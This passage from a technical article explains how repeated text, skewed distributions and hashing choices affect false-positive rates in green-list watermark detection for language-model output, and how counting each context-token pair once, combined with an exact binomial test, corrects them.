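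For longer texts, the correction has almost no effect on detection. At 200 tokens, the exact threshold is 77 green tokens instead of 75, and a text with the same share of green tokens would have about 140, far above both. The exact test uses the same information as the z-test, so there is little reason to keep the normal curve. Later work has largely moved toward the exact test. Cai and colleagues describe the binomial count as a replacement for the z-score, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* uses a binomial test for the same reason.

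### Green lists of a fixed size

Even when no context-token pair repeats, the original scheme does not quite satisfy the binomial assumption. Each green list has a fixed size, so the colours of different tokens that follow the same context are slightly negatively correlated. Tokens that follow different contexts are coloured by separate lists and do not have this correlation.

These small negative correlations make the green count vary less than the formula assumes. Let m be the number of different tokens that follow a given context in the text. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* shows that the variance of the green count is

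Tγ(1 − γ) × [1 − Σ m(m − 1) / (T(|V| − 1))],

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary, the sum runs over all contexts and T counts each pair once. A context that occurs only once adds nothing to the sum.

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) corrects the z-test by dividing the z-score by the square root of the bracketed factor. It proves that the corrected score approaches the normal distribution as the text gets longer, provided no single context accounts for too much of the text. The uncorrected test uses too large a standard deviation, so its scores are slightly too low and the test is more cautious. Skew at γ = 0.25 causes an error in the opposite direction.

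This reduction in variance is also far too small to cancel the skew. If "the" occurs 12 times in a 200-token text, each time before a different word, those 12 pairs reduce the variance by about 0.001% with a vocabulary of 50,000. In the most extreme case, where all 200 tokens are different and share one green list, the variance falls by 0.4% and a z-score of 4 becomes 4.008. The same extreme in the 25-token example would lower the probability of 15 or more green tokens by less than 1%, whereas skew makes that probability almost seven times the rate given by the normal curve.

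The effect becomes visible only when a text uses up a large part of a list. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* shows this by simulating texts with tiny vocabularies. With 15 possible tokens and one preceding token as context, there are only 225 pairs, and a text of 100 or 200 distinct pairs uses a large share of them. The fixed-size lists then produced a distribution clearly different from both the normal and the binomial, while independently coloured lists matched the theory. In a second simulation with a larger vocabulary, the two kinds of list gave nearly the same result. The paper's captions give this vocabulary as 50 tokens and the text length as 200, but its main text gives 20 and 100. These vocabularies are thousands of times smaller than a real one, and the paper concludes that there is almost no effect on reported p-values in most practical cases.

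The correction could matter more when someone joins many texts and tests them as one. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* joins the replies to 1,000 prompts to test whether a model carries a particular watermark. If 2,000 different tokens followed "the" somewhere in such a collection, the variance of their combined green count would be 4% lower than the simple formula gives.

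Colouring each token independently removes the problem. The size of the green list then varies slightly, averaging 12,500 with a standard deviation of about 97 (less than 1%) for 50,000 tokens and γ = 0.25. The binomial test becomes exact for any text that the detector scores without repeats, under the usual assumption that the pseudorandom numbers behave like random ones. Ceppi and Sanchez colour tokens this way to save time, so an operator who adopts their faster method also gets the exact test. Self-hashing has nearly the same effect even with shuffles, because each candidate token gets its colour from its own shuffle.

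## Why repeated text raises false positives

The exact binomial test avoids the z-test's normal approximation, but both tests assume that each token is an independent trial. Repeated text breaks this assumption. In the "Barack Obama" example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, "Obama" is either always green after "Barack" or always red. If an article contains the name 20 times, the detector counts 20 independent results, although the key gives them all the same color.

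*Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* explains that a repeat in a watermark test can be an exact duplicate, which adds no information. In most other data that are not independent, such as repeated measurements of the same patient, each new observation still adds some. A repeat is an exact duplicate only when the whole context-token pair recurs. If an article has "Barack Obama" in one place and "Barack and" in another, the detector uses the same green list twice, but the colours of "Obama" and "and" are still almost independent.

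### How repeats widen the spread of scores

Suppose that the distinct context-token pairs in a text occur m₁, m₂, m₃, … times, so that these numbers add up to T. Let cᵢ be 1 if pair i is green and 0 if it is red. The green count is then

g = m₁c₁ + m₂c₂ + m₃c₃ + …

Each cᵢ has mean γ, so the mean of g is γ(m₁ + m₂ + …) = γT, exactly as without repetition. The variance does change. Each cᵢ has variance γ(1 − γ), and multiplying a quantity by m multiplies its variance by m². If different pairs have independent colours, the variance of g is

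γ(1 − γ) · (m₁² + m₂² + m₃² + …).

The z-score divides by the standard deviation that g would have without repetition, √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The variance of z is therefore

V = (m₁² + m₂² + m₃² + …) / T.

If no pair recurs, every m is 1 and V = 1, as the test assumes. Any repeat makes V larger. V is the number of times a token's pair occurs in the text, averaged over all tokens.

Since the mean stays the same, repetition doesn't favour green over red. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) prove this for h = 0, where the green list is fixed, in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*. They show that the z-score of any fixed text, however repetitive, averages zero over all possible green lists. Repetition instead pushes scores away from zero in both directions. One unmarked LLaMA-13B output printed in the paper scored −2.4, and under the normal curve only about 1 text in 130 would score that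 low. This is only one example, but with a fixed green list every recurrence of a common word counts as a repeat, so such scores should be more frequent than under the normal curve.

Repetition can also cause missed detections by lowering a text's score. Without repetition, a weakly watermarked text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, in which each token is green with probability 0.45, has about a 1 in 70 chance of falling short of the 75 green tokens needed for detection. If the same token pair accounts for 20 of the tokens and is red, the chance rises to about 1 in 6. Repeated phrases are usually predictable, so the watermark barely influences their colour, and with γ = 0.25 the pair will be red more often than green.

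Wang and Li measured the wider spread on human text in five collections, using their byte-based watermark. The formula for V also applies to this watermark, because a repeated combination of context and byte always gets the same score. When their detector counted every occurrence, the standard deviation of z was 1.33 on Chinese web text (V = 1.8) and 1.14 on German (V = 1.3), instead of 1. The share of scores above 2 rose to 5.1% for Chinese and 4.0% for German, compared with a nominal 2.28%.

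### One pair that occurs 20 times

Consider a human text of 200 tokens in which one pair occurs 20 times and the other 180 pairs once each. Then

V = (20² + 180 · 1²) / 200 = 580 / 200 = 2.9,

and the standard deviation of z is 1.70. The share of green tokens is as uncertain as it would be in a text of only 200 / 2.9 = 69 tokens without repeats. The text actually contains 181 distinct pairs, so a detector that counts every repeat does much worse than one that ignores them.

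We can find the false-positive rate by considering separately the cases where the repeated pair is green and where it is red. With γ = 0.5, a text needs at least 129 green tokens to score above 4.

- With probability 0.5 the pair is green and supplies 20 green tokens. The other 180 must supply 109, where 90 would be average. This has a probability of 0.28%.
- With probability 0.5 the pair is red. The other 180 must supply all 129, which practically never happens.

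The false-positive rate is therefore half of 0.28%, or 0.14%, about 45 times the nominal 0.003%.

With γ = 0.25, a text needs 75 green tokens to be flagged. The repeated pair is now green only a quarter of the time. When it is, at least 55 of the other 180 tokens must also be green, compared with an average of 45, and the probability of that is 5.3%. The overall false-positive rate is therefore about 1.3%, more than 400 times the nominal rate.

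The next table gives the same calculation for other numbers of repeats. All the texts have 200 tokens, and only one pair recurs.

| Occurrences of the pair | V | False-positive rate at z > 4, γ = 0.25 | False-positive rate at z > 4, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.006% | 0.0025% |
| 10 | 1.45 | 0.07% | 0.015% |
| 20 | 2.90 | 1.3% | 0.14% |
| 40 | 8.80 | 21% | 4.5% |

Ten repeats multiply the false-positive rate by about 12 for γ = 0.25 and 6 for γ = 0.5. The effect is larger for the smaller green list because a green token is less likely there by chance, so each one raises the z-score more. A green pair that occurs m times raises the average z-score by m√((1 − γ)/(γT)). For 20 repeats, this is 2.4 when γ = 0.25 and 1.4 when γ = 0.5.

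The false-positive rate depends on more than V. A normal curve with a variance of 2.9 would put 0.9% of scores above 4 for either value of γ, which is too many for γ = 0.5 and too few for γ = 0.25. When one pair accounts for most of the repetition, the scores form two humps, one for each colour the pair can have, instead of one wider bell. Dividing the score by √V is therefore not enough to correct the z-test. Zhao and colleagues' bound on false positives uses both V and the number of times the most frequent token occurs.

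### Why a longer text may not help

Zhao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which someone asks a model to repeat the word "Goal" a hundred thousand times like a football commentator. They use a fixed green list, so either every token of the output is green or none is. The same happens with h = 1, apart from the first word, because "Goal" then always follows "Goal". If the word is green, the z-score is

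(T − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)) = √(T(1 − γ)/γ).

If the repeated word is green, the score exceeds 4 from the sixth token when γ = 0.25 and from the seventeenth when γ = 0.5. From then on, the probability that the detector flags the text is exactly γ, however long the text gets. A person who typed the same word for a page would have a 1 in 4 chance of a false positive with γ = 0.25 and a 1 in 2 chance with γ = 0.5. When the word is green, a longer text raises the score further. At 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, the score is 24.5 and the exact binomial test gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹²⁰, although the actual probability of this result is 1 in 4.

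A second example shows that the test can fail even when each token on its own has the right chance of being green. Zhao and colleagues imagine a model that picks its first token uniformly at random and then repeats it. Each position, taken alone, is green with probability γ, as the test assumes, but the whole text is still either all green or all red. For γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, watermarking this model raises the chance of an all-green text from 0.25 to 0.71. An all-green text of any length is therefore less than three times as likely with the watermark as without it, which is the same evidence a single green token would give.

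Less extreme repetition has a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues also mention a prompt asking for the English alphabet 200 times. If every letter is one token, the output has 5,200 tokens but only 26 separate colour assignments, and V = 200. With γ = 0.5, the score passes 4 if at least 14 of the 26 letters are green, which has a probability of 42%. With γ = 0.25, at least eight letters must be green, which has a probability of 32%.

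Copying a passage has the same effect. If a document consists of k copies of one passage, T and every m grow k-fold, so the z-score grows by a factor of √k. For γ = 0.5, a passage of 200 tokens with 110 green ones scores 1.41. Under the normal approximation, about 1 in 13 unmarked passages scores at least that high. Nine copies in a row score 4.24, and the detector flags the document.

The test normally becomes more reliable as a text gets longer, but repetition can reverse this. If one pair makes up a constant share p of a text and no other pair repeats, then V = p²T + 1 − p, which grows with T. Under a fixed green list, the pair is a single word. If "the" makes up 6% of a text, it raises V to 1.7 at 200 tokens and 4.5 at 1,000. With h = 1, the detector instead counts pairs such as "of the", which are much rarer. A pair that makes up 1% of a text barely changes V at 200 tokens but raises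 it to 2 at 10,000.

### Which texts repeat themselves

Most phrases that writers repeat on purpose have little effect on the false-positive rate. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* collects examples from literature. Gatsby exclaims "Why of course you can!" twice in a row, the watch in *Moby-Dick* calls "All's well!" twice, and Antony repeatedly says that Brutus is an honourable man. When a phrase of L tokens recurs, the detector scores L − h of its pairs again, because the contexts of the first h tokens include text from before the phrase, which differs between occurrences. Gatsby's exclamation has six tokens, so with h = 1 it creates five pairs that occur twice. In a text of 200 tokens this gives V = 1.05, which hardly changes the false-positive rate.

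Formats that require the same tokens repeatedly cause problems. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* names programming and mathematical writing as particularly repetitive, and it identifies lists as a common source of repeats in model output. Tables, form letters and legal forms have the same property. Even the news articles in the 2023 experiments contain such passages. One prompt that Kirchenbauer and colleagues print comes from an ice hockey report that gives the time of an update in a dozen time zones. A colon followed by "28" occurs 12 times in it, and "28" followed by "PM" occurs seven times. If the tokenizer makes these pieces separate tokens and no other pair recurs, a 200-token text with this passage has V = 1.87. With γ = 0.25 and h = 1, its false-positive rate is about 0.3%, roughly 100 times the nominal rate.

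Kirchenbauer and colleagues presented this report as an example of text too predictable to carry a strong watermark. Its rigid format also makes a human-written version more likely to trigger the detector, so lists and forms have higher rates of both false negatives and false positives.

Fernandez and colleagues found a much more extreme case in ordinary Wikipedia text. The article is about *Nesothrips*, a genus of small insects, and consists of one sentence followed by a long list. With γ = 0.25 and h = 2, its first 256 tokens had a p-value of 10⁻²¹, which corresponds to roughly 130 to 136 green tokens, where 64 would be average. If such p-values were correct, the chance of finding one in a million tests would be 1 in 10¹⁵. Fernandez and colleagues nevertheless call the article a typical example of the effect of repeated tokens, and they attribute the low p-value to the line breaks and bullets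 that begin each entry.

Suppose a list has 24 entries that each begin with the same six tokens, such as a line break, a bullet, a space and the three tokens of "Nesothrips". With h = 2, each entry then contains the same four pairs. These account for 96 of the 256 tokens, and V is 9.6 even if nothing else recurs. If all four pairs are green, the text has 136 green tokens on average, enough for a p-value of about 10⁻²¹. But the probability that all four are green is 0.25⁴, or 1 in 256. The exact binomial test doesn't prevent the error, because it also treats the 96 tokens as independent results.

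### What a wider context changes

Kirchenbauer and colleagues preferred to count each sequence only once, but they also suggested increasing h, so that a colour recurs only when a longer run of tokens recurs. With h = 2, the colour of "Obama" also depends on the word before "Barack", so "President Barack Obama" and "when Barack Obama" count as two independent results. If the author always writes "President Barack Obama", however, the colour still repeats, and the operator needs h = 3 to make it vary.

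In general, a recurring phrase of L tokens causes repeats until h reaches L. Go programmers, for example, check for errors with a standard three-line block that often appears many times in one file. Suppose the block takes ten tokens and occurs ten times in a 400-token file with no other repeats. The table shows how V falls as the context gets wider.

| Context width h | Pairs that occur ten times | V |
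|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |

Using four preceding tokens instead of one removes most repeats from ordinary prose, where recurring phrases are short. With h = 4, Gatsby's exclamation creates only two repeated pairs, and the four-token call from *Moby-Dick* creates none. The Go file improves much less. On Wikipedia text, Fernandez and colleagues found that the z-test's error rates moved closer to the nominal rates as h grew, but they concluded that reliable p-values would need an h far above 8.

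In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same limit when they studied a related problem, phrases that recur across many texts under one key. Their detector already counted each pair only once per text. With h = 4, no key produced clearly too many false positives on ordinary web text, but some keys still did on computer code.

A wide context also makes the watermark easier to remove. If someone replaces one token in ten at random, 81% of the original pairs remain intact with h = 1 but only 39% with h = 8. An operator who relied on h alone to control false positives would have to give up much of the watermark's resistance to editing.

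### Repeats that skip and min hashing create

The argument for a wide context assumes that the green list depends on all h preceding tokens. Skip and min hashing use only one of them, so two different runs of tokens can produce the same colour.

With skip hashing at h = 4, for example, "day" has the same colour in "cold and very wet day" and "cold but quite dry day" because "cold" is four tokens earlier in both. In prose, such pairs may recur less often than fixed phrases, but in tables and lists the same two tokens often appear a fixed distance apart with different entries between them.

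With min hashing, a token with a small hash value determines the green list almost everywhere it appears. Suppose that "the" has the smallest hash value in a 200-token text and occurs 12 times, at least four positions apart. Each occurrence determines the list for the next four positions, so 48 positions share one green list. If the comma and the word "of" each occur four times among these positions, they alone raise V to 1.12, even though no run of five tokens recurs. Under another key, "the" may have a large hash value and determine few lists, so the amount of repetition in a text depends on the key as well as the words.

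Min hashing also creates repeats within short phrases. In "from time to time", the second "time" comes two positions after the first, so their four-token contexts share two tokens and cover six positions in total. If the tokens in those six positions are all different, a shared token has the smallest hash value with probability 2/6, or one third. When this happens, both occurrences of "time" have the same list and therefore the same colour. Under additive hashing, their contexts would almost always give different lists.

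Additive hashing has a milder version of the problem, because two unrelated contexts get the same list if their token numbers have the same sum. With h = 4 and a vocabulary of 50,000, only about 200,000 sums are possible. Such matches rarely affect the count, because the scored token must also be the same.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced skip and min hashing in June 2023 because the green list often stays the same when someone edits the context. If two of the four preceding tokens disappear, for example, min hashing still has a 50% chance of producing the same list. This also means that different contexts can share a list, which is why these variants produce repeats. Self-hashing doesn't remove them, since the same seed and the same candidate token always give the same colour, so the Maryland group's recommended setting, self-hashing with the min rule and h = 4, is also affected.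 A detector that looks only for recurring runs of five tokens will miss these duplicates. To find them, it has to compare both the token that supplied the seed and the token being scored.

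## Counting each pair once: the correction and the measured rates

A detector can avoid the errors that repetition causes by scoring repeated material only once. Fernandez and colleagues tried two rules for this. The context rule skips a token if the h tokens before it were also the context for an earlier token. The pair rule, usually called deduplication, skips a token only if the same context-token pair has occurred before.

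### The two rules step by step

Under the pair rule, the detector works through the text as follows:

1. It starts with an empty record of pairs, a green count of zero and T = 0.
2. At each position, it looks up the token together with the h tokens before it.
3. If the record already contains this pair, the detector moves on and changes neither count.
4. Otherwise it adds the pair to the record and raises T by one. If the token is green, it also raises the green count by one.
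5. At the end, it computes the z-score or the exact p-value from the two counts.

T must also exclude the repeats. If it included them, the expected green count would be too high and every score too low. A skipped token still belongs to the context of the tokens after it. The detector can score any one occurrence of a pair, since they all have the same colour.

The table applies both rules to "the cat and the dog and the cat" with h = 1, counting each word as one token. The first word has no context, so seven tokens remain.

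| Context | Token | Context rule | Pair rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | cat | scores it | scores it |
| cat | and | scores it | scores it |
| and | the | scores it | scores it |
| the | dog | skips it | scores it |
| dog | and | scores it | scores it |
| and | the | skips it | skips it |
| the | cat | skips it | skips it |

The context rule skips "dog" because "the" has already served as a context, but the pair rule scores it because "the dog" is a new pair. The colour of "dog" after "the" is almost independent of the colour of "cat" after "the", so the context rule discards useful evidence. If "the" occurs 12 times in a text, each time before a different word, the context rule drops 11 tokens and the pair rule drops none. Fernandez and colleagues preferred the pair rule because it scores more tokens and so detects more watermarked texts.

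With h = 0, the context rule fails because the context is empty at every position, so the rule would score only one token in the whole text. The pair rule scores each distinct token once, and the test counts how many of those distinct tokens are green.

The context rule has one small statistical advantage. It uses each green list only once, which removes the slight correlation that *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* describes between tokens that share a fixed-size list. For a real vocabulary, that correlation is too small to justify losing tokens to remove it.

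### What happens to the variance

Consider again the human text of 200 tokens in which one pair occurs 20 times and 180 others occur once. Deduplication leaves 181 pairs, each with a multiplicity of 1, so the variance of z is

V = (181 · 1²) / 181 = 1,

as the test assumes. The false-positive rates fall accordingly.

| | Every occurrence counted | Each pair counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens scored | 200 | 181 |
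| V | 2.90 | 1.00 |
| Green tokens needed for z > 4, γ = 0.25 | 75 | 69 |
| False-positive rate, γ = 0.25 | 1.3% | 0.0066% |
| Green tokens needed for z > 4, γ = 0.5 | 129 | 118 |
| False-positive rate, γ = 0.5 | 0.14% | 0.0026% |

With γ = 0.25, the corrected false-positive rate is still twice the nominal 0.003%. The exact binomial test removes the remaining error, which comes from skew.

The correction also makes the extreme cases harmless. A page that repeats only the word "Goal" contains one distinct pair when h = 1, so for γ = 0.25 its z-score is at most 1.7, however long the page is. For the alphabet written out 200 times, the detector needs 16 green letters out of 26 to flag the text, instead of eight, and the chance of a false positive falls from 32% to about 0.009%. Nine copies of one passage score nearly the same as a single copy.

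### A million detections on Wikipedia text

Fernandez and colleagues ran enough tests of the correction to measure false-positive rates of a few in 100,000. They split 100,000 Wikipedia texts in many languages with LLaMA's tokenizer and used 256 tokens from each. They scored every text under 10 keys with γ = 0.25, which gave a million tests for each context width. None of the texts carried the watermark, so every flag was a false positive. If a test's p-values are right, 1% of such texts have a p-value below 1%, 0.1% below 0.1%, and so on. They compared the measured share with the nominal one over a range of rates.

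The z-test's measured false-positive rates were much higher than the nominal ones. A wider context helped, but the p-values were unreliable even at h = 8.

Skew explains part of the excess. For 256 tokens and γ = 0.25, the rule z > 4 would flag about 65 texts per million even if no pair recurred, compared with a nominal 32. The exact test removes the effect of skew, which narrowed the gap, particularly at low rates. The measured rates were still too high because of repetition.

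When the researchers combined the exact test with the pair rule, the measured and nominal rates matched, in their words, "perfectly", except at h = 0, where the measured rate remained slightly too high. They repeated the three comparisons on Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner's Gumbel-max watermark, which changes the sampling step instead of the probabilities, and the correction worked there too.

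This is strong evidence for the corrected test at rates down to about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a million detections should produce ten false positives, though the number would usually vary between 5 and 16 by chance. The paper also claims close control at rates below 1 in a million, but there we would expect less than one false positive for each context width, so the claim relies more on the formula than on the measurement. The reported rates also pool all ten keys, which can hide differences between them.

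Fernandez and colleagues do not explain the excess at h = 0. One possible cause is the small number of keys. With h = 0, each key produces a single green list, so commas, line breaks and other common tokens keep the same colours across all 100,000 texts. Ten keys give only ten independent colourings of those tokens, and an unlucky set could raise the pooled rate. Averaged over all possible keys, the corrected test should not flag any fixed text more often than the stated false-positive rate, because the text's distinct tokens have almost independent colours.

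### Who proposed the correction, and who tested it

The idea of counting each pair once comes from the first paper by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the paper contains no ablation comparing the detector with and without the correction, and that Kirchenbauer's group did not use the correction in its further experiments. The first paper's error rates, at most one false positive in about 500 texts per run, would therefore come from a detector that counted every repeat.

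In an appendix to their June 2023 paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues at Maryland reported their own comparison for the scheme with h = 1. Without the correction, the false-positive rate was slightly higher than the normal curve gives for the same z-score. Skipping repeated pairs removed most of the difference. On long texts, the z-score threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1% settled near 3.09 with the correction and stayed higher without it.

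The appendix gives no sample size for this check, and the paper states only that its measurements generally use more than 500 texts. At a rate of 0.1%, 500 texts would contain an average of 0.5 false positives, so a reliable threshold would need a much larger sample. Kirchenbauer and colleagues refer readers to Fernandez and colleagues for a more thorough analysis, and chose to report measured error rates rather than p-values in their own other experiments.

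The Maryland group reported "slightly" too many false positives, while the Wikipedia experiment found "much higher" rates. The difference in texts may explain the gap. The Maryland group worked mainly with English web text, whereas the Wikipedia sample covered many languages and included list articles such as the one on *Nesothrips*. The Wikipedia experiment also examined much lower false-positive rates, where repetition distorts the results most.

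### Measurements on five collections of human text

Wang and Li give a more recent comparison, with figures for each kind of text. Their watermark, ByteMark, scores bytes instead of green tokens and uses the eight preceding bytes as context. Its false-positive rates therefore do not apply directly to green lists, but repetition affects both schemes in the same way.

The test set had 1,000 human texts each from English web pages (C4), English Wikipedia and a collection of long answers to questions (LFQA), and 1,500 each from Chinese and German web pages. Every text was cut to 400 characters and scored under five keys, both with every occurrence of a pair counted and with each pair counted only once.

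| Texts | Standard deviation of z, all / once | Scores above 2, all / once | Scores above 3, all / once |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 1.03 / 0.99 | 2.7% / 2.0% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| English Wikipedia | 1.00 / 0.97 | 2.4% / 2.2% | 0.04% / 0.08% |
| Long answers | 1.05 / 1.01 | 3.0% / 2.4% | 0.24% / 0.20% |
| Chinese web | 1.33 / 0.98 | 5.1% / 1.9% | 1.31% / 0.08% |
| German web | 1.14 / 0.98 | 4.0% / 2.1% | 0.63% / 0.08% |
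| Normal curve | 1.00 | 2.28% | 0.135% |

The correction made little difference on the English texts, so a researcher who tested only these could miss the effect of repetition. On the Chinese texts, the uncorrected detector gave scores above 2 at more than twice the nominal rate and scores above 3 at almost ten times the nominal rate. Of its 7,500 scores, 36 (0.48%) were above 4, about 150 times the nominal rate. Checking the detector only at a low threshold can therefore greatly understate how far the false-positive rate exceeds its nominal value at the higher threshold an operator uses.

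The Chinese texts probably repeat more because most Chinese characters take three bytes to store. An eight-byte context therefore covers fewer than three Chinese characters, compared with eight English letters, and short combinations of characters recur with the same context. An operator who checks a detector only on English text could miss this effect.

With each pair counted once, the standard deviation of the scores was within 0.03 of 1 in all five collections. None of the 30,000 corrected scores exceeded 4, while the normal curve predicts about one. This result agrees with the theory, but it only shows, with 95% confidence, that the false-positive rate is below about 0.01%, three times the nominal rate. The texts were also short, and longer ones leave more room for repetition.

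### What deduplication costs

Scoring fewer tokens lowers the average z-score of watermarked text. If deduplication reduces T tokens to M and the watermark affects all pairs equally, the average score is multiplied by √(M/T). For the text with 181 distinct pairs among 200 tokens, the loss is 5%. In another of Wang and Li's tests, 50 human texts from the English web contained 22,206 bytes and 21,359 distinct pairs, so the detector dropped about 4% of the bytes. A watermarked text with the same amount of repetition would lose about 2% of its score.

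The loss is larger when the context is narrow. Fernandez and colleagues had Guanaco-7b, a chatbot based on LLaMA, answer 1,000 prompts under each of 10 keys, then ran the corrected test with a permitted false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The test scored an average of about 150 tokens per answer at h = 1 and h = 4, but only about 100 at h = 0, because every recurrence of a word there is a repeat. If each scored token carries the same signal, scoring a third fewer tokens lowers the average z-score by 18%. The table shows how many watermarked answers the test detected with γ = 0.25.

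| δ | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 41% | 44% |
| 3 | 58% | 77% | 76% |
| 4 | 70% | 88% | 88% |

All these figures come from the corrected test, so they do not separate the loss from deduplication from the other effects of h. For example, a narrow context makes the watermarked model repeat itself more often, because the same bias favours the same word each time a short context recurs. The detector then discards those repeats.

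Deduplication can also help the detector find watermarked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued this in their first paper, because repeated phrases are usually predictable and carry little of the watermark. In the earlier example, a weakly watermarked text of 200 tokens contains one predictable pair 20 times. If the pair is red, a detector that counts every occurrence misses the text about 17% of the time. Deduplication counts the pair as one red token and lowers the miss rate to 3%. If the pair is green, deduplication raises the miss rate from almost zero to about 2%. With γ = 0.25, a predictable pair is red three times in four, so deduplication lowers the overall miss rate from about 12% to 3%.

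An operator might instead keep the repeats and divide by the correct standard deviation, √(γ(1 − γ)(m₁² + m₂² + …)). The score then has the right variance, but it does not necessarily follow the normal curve. Wang and Li prove that this approach also gains nothing if the watermark raises the expected score of every distinct pair equally. With M distinct pairs, the average score with repeats, divided by the average score without them, is

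(m₁ + m₂ + …) / √(M · (m₁² + m₂² + …)).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when all pairs occur equally often. For the pair that occurs 20 times in 200 tokens, the ratio is 200 / √(181 · 580), or 0.62. Counting the repeats with the correct variance would reduce the watermark's signal by 38% compared with ignoring them.

The generator can also account for repetition. *TextSeal* describes repeated context masking, a technique from SynthID-Text in which the program keeps a list of the contexts it has used and samples without the watermark when one recurs. This stops the watermark from repeatedly pushing the model towards the same word. If an operator used masking with green lists, tokens after a repeated context would carry no watermark, and the context rule would suit the detector better than the pair rule. The detector would still need its own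 correction to protect human writers, because masking doesn't affect the repeats in their texts.

### When the hash ignores part of the context

The detector has to record whatever determines a token's colour, which is not always the full run of h + 1 tokens. The table shows what counts as a repeat under each hashing variant.

| Variant | The detector skips a token if these have occurred together before |
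|---|---|
| Additive | the sum of the h preceding token numbers, and the token itself |
| Skip | the token h places back, and the token itself |
| Min | the preceding token with the smallest hash value, and the token itself |
| Self-hash with Min | the same two tokens as for Min |

A simple way to cover all four is to record the seed that the context produces, together with the scored token. With additive hashing, this also catches contexts that contain the same tokens in a different order.

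In the 200-token text where min hashing takes the seed from "the" at 48 positions, a detector that skips only repeated runs of five tokens skips nothing, and V stays at 1.12. A detector that records the seed drops six tokens and scores the remaining 194, which brings V back to 1. The number of scored tokens depends on the key because the seeds do.

Min hashing can also leave fewer tokens to score because it makes the model's output more repetitive. In the June 2023 paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured diversity by how rarely runs of tokens recur, and found that at larger context widths, text with min hashing was less diverse than text with additive or skip hashing. Their recommended combination of self-hashing, the min rule and h = 4 was about as diverse as the original scheme with h = 1.

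## Proved bounds for texts of finite length

The million detections on Wikipedia support the corrected test down to rates of about 1 in 100,000, but only as an average over the texts that Fernandez and colleagues used. A proof can cover every text, however odd or repetitive, by treating the text as fixed and drawing the key at random. The false-positive rate of that text is then the share of possible keys under which the detector flags it, so the proof requires no assumptions about how people write.

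Zhao and colleagues proved a bound on the false-positive rate for texts of finite length in June 2023. It is correct but far too weak to set a threshold for an ordinary essay. A simpler inequality gives a much tighter bound, and the exact binomial test after deduplication gives a tighter one still.

### One green list for every position

The bound applies to Unigram-Watermark, a simplified scheme that shuffles the vocabulary once for each key. The first fraction γ of the shuffled list is green at every position in every text, so h = 0. The scheme uses the same bias and z-score formula as the original. Replacing one token in a finished text can change only that token's colour, whereas with h = 1 it can also change the next token's. Zhao and colleagues prefer a fixed list for this reason.

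However, an outsider can try to learn the list. The researchers collected 2,500 watermarked outputs, about 0.7 million tokens, and guessed that a token was green if it was more frequent there than in human text. The guesses were informative but far from certain. An attacker then replaced supposedly green words with supposedly red synonyms. The detector still ranked an altered watermarked text above an unmarked one about 93% of the time, compared with 84% when the attacker knew the true list. In both cases perplexity rose from 45 to about 190, so the attack badly damaged the writing.

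For texts of 200 tokens, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, Zhao and colleagues suggest a threshold of 6. They chose it by experiment, and their theorem does not support it. At that threshold, their detector flagged none of the unmarked texts and caught 94% to 100% of the watermarked ones, depending on the model and the kind of text. TOEFL essays also scored well below 6.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that a text has T tokens. V is again the number of times a token occurs in the text, averaged over all its tokens, and C_max is the number of times the most frequent token occurs. If all the tokens are different, both equal 1. By Theorem 3.3 of the paper, for any fixed text and any rate α, a random green list gives the text a z-score above

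√(64 · V · ln(9/α) / (1 − γ)) + 16 · C_max · ln(9/α) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

with probability at most α.

The text can come from a person or from an unwatermarked model with any decoding method, as long as the text does not depend on the green list. The paper's theorem on missed detections assumes more, namely that the model spreads its probability over enough tokens and that favouring green tokens now does not make them rarer later in the text.

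The proof turns the green count into a sum over a random shuffle:

1. Draw a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each place in the shuffled list. In the green columns, write the number of times the row's token occurs in the text. In the red columns, write 0.
2. The shuffle sends each token to one column. Adding up the entries where the tokens land gives the green count.
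3. Albert (2018), in *Concentration inequalities for randomly permuted sums*, gives a bound for such sums. Let Q be the sum of the squares of all entries divided by the number of rows, and C the largest entry. For any x > 0, the sum differs from its mean by 2√(Qx) + Cx or more with probability at most 8e^(1/16) · e^(−x/16).
4. In this table, Q = γTV and C = C_max. Choosing x = 16 ln(9/α) makes the probability at most α, because 8e^(1/16) is about 8.5. Dividing by √(Tγ(1 − γ)) turns the difference into a z-score.

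Inequalities of this form are named after Sergei Bernstein. The term with Q reflects the spread of the sum, and the term with C allows for a single entry that contributes a lot. Bernstein's original inequality requires independent terms, but the version for shuffles also covers the slight dependence between tokens on a list of fixed size.

No single threshold can keep the false-positive rate below γ for every text, as the page of repeated "Goal" shows, so the bound has to depend on the text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the detector compute V and C_max for each text and use them to set the threshold.

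They add that the bound also applies to wider contexts. When h is 1 or more, V and C_max count context-token pairs instead of tokens, so both are usually smaller.

### What the theorem requires of a real text

For a text of 200 different tokens, with γ = 0.5 and a permitted false-positive rate of 1%, the logarithm of 900 is 6.80, the two terms are 29.5 and 15.4, and the threshold is about 45. The z-score is only 14.1 even if all 200 tokens are green, so the text cannot reach the threshold, which would require 418 green tokens.

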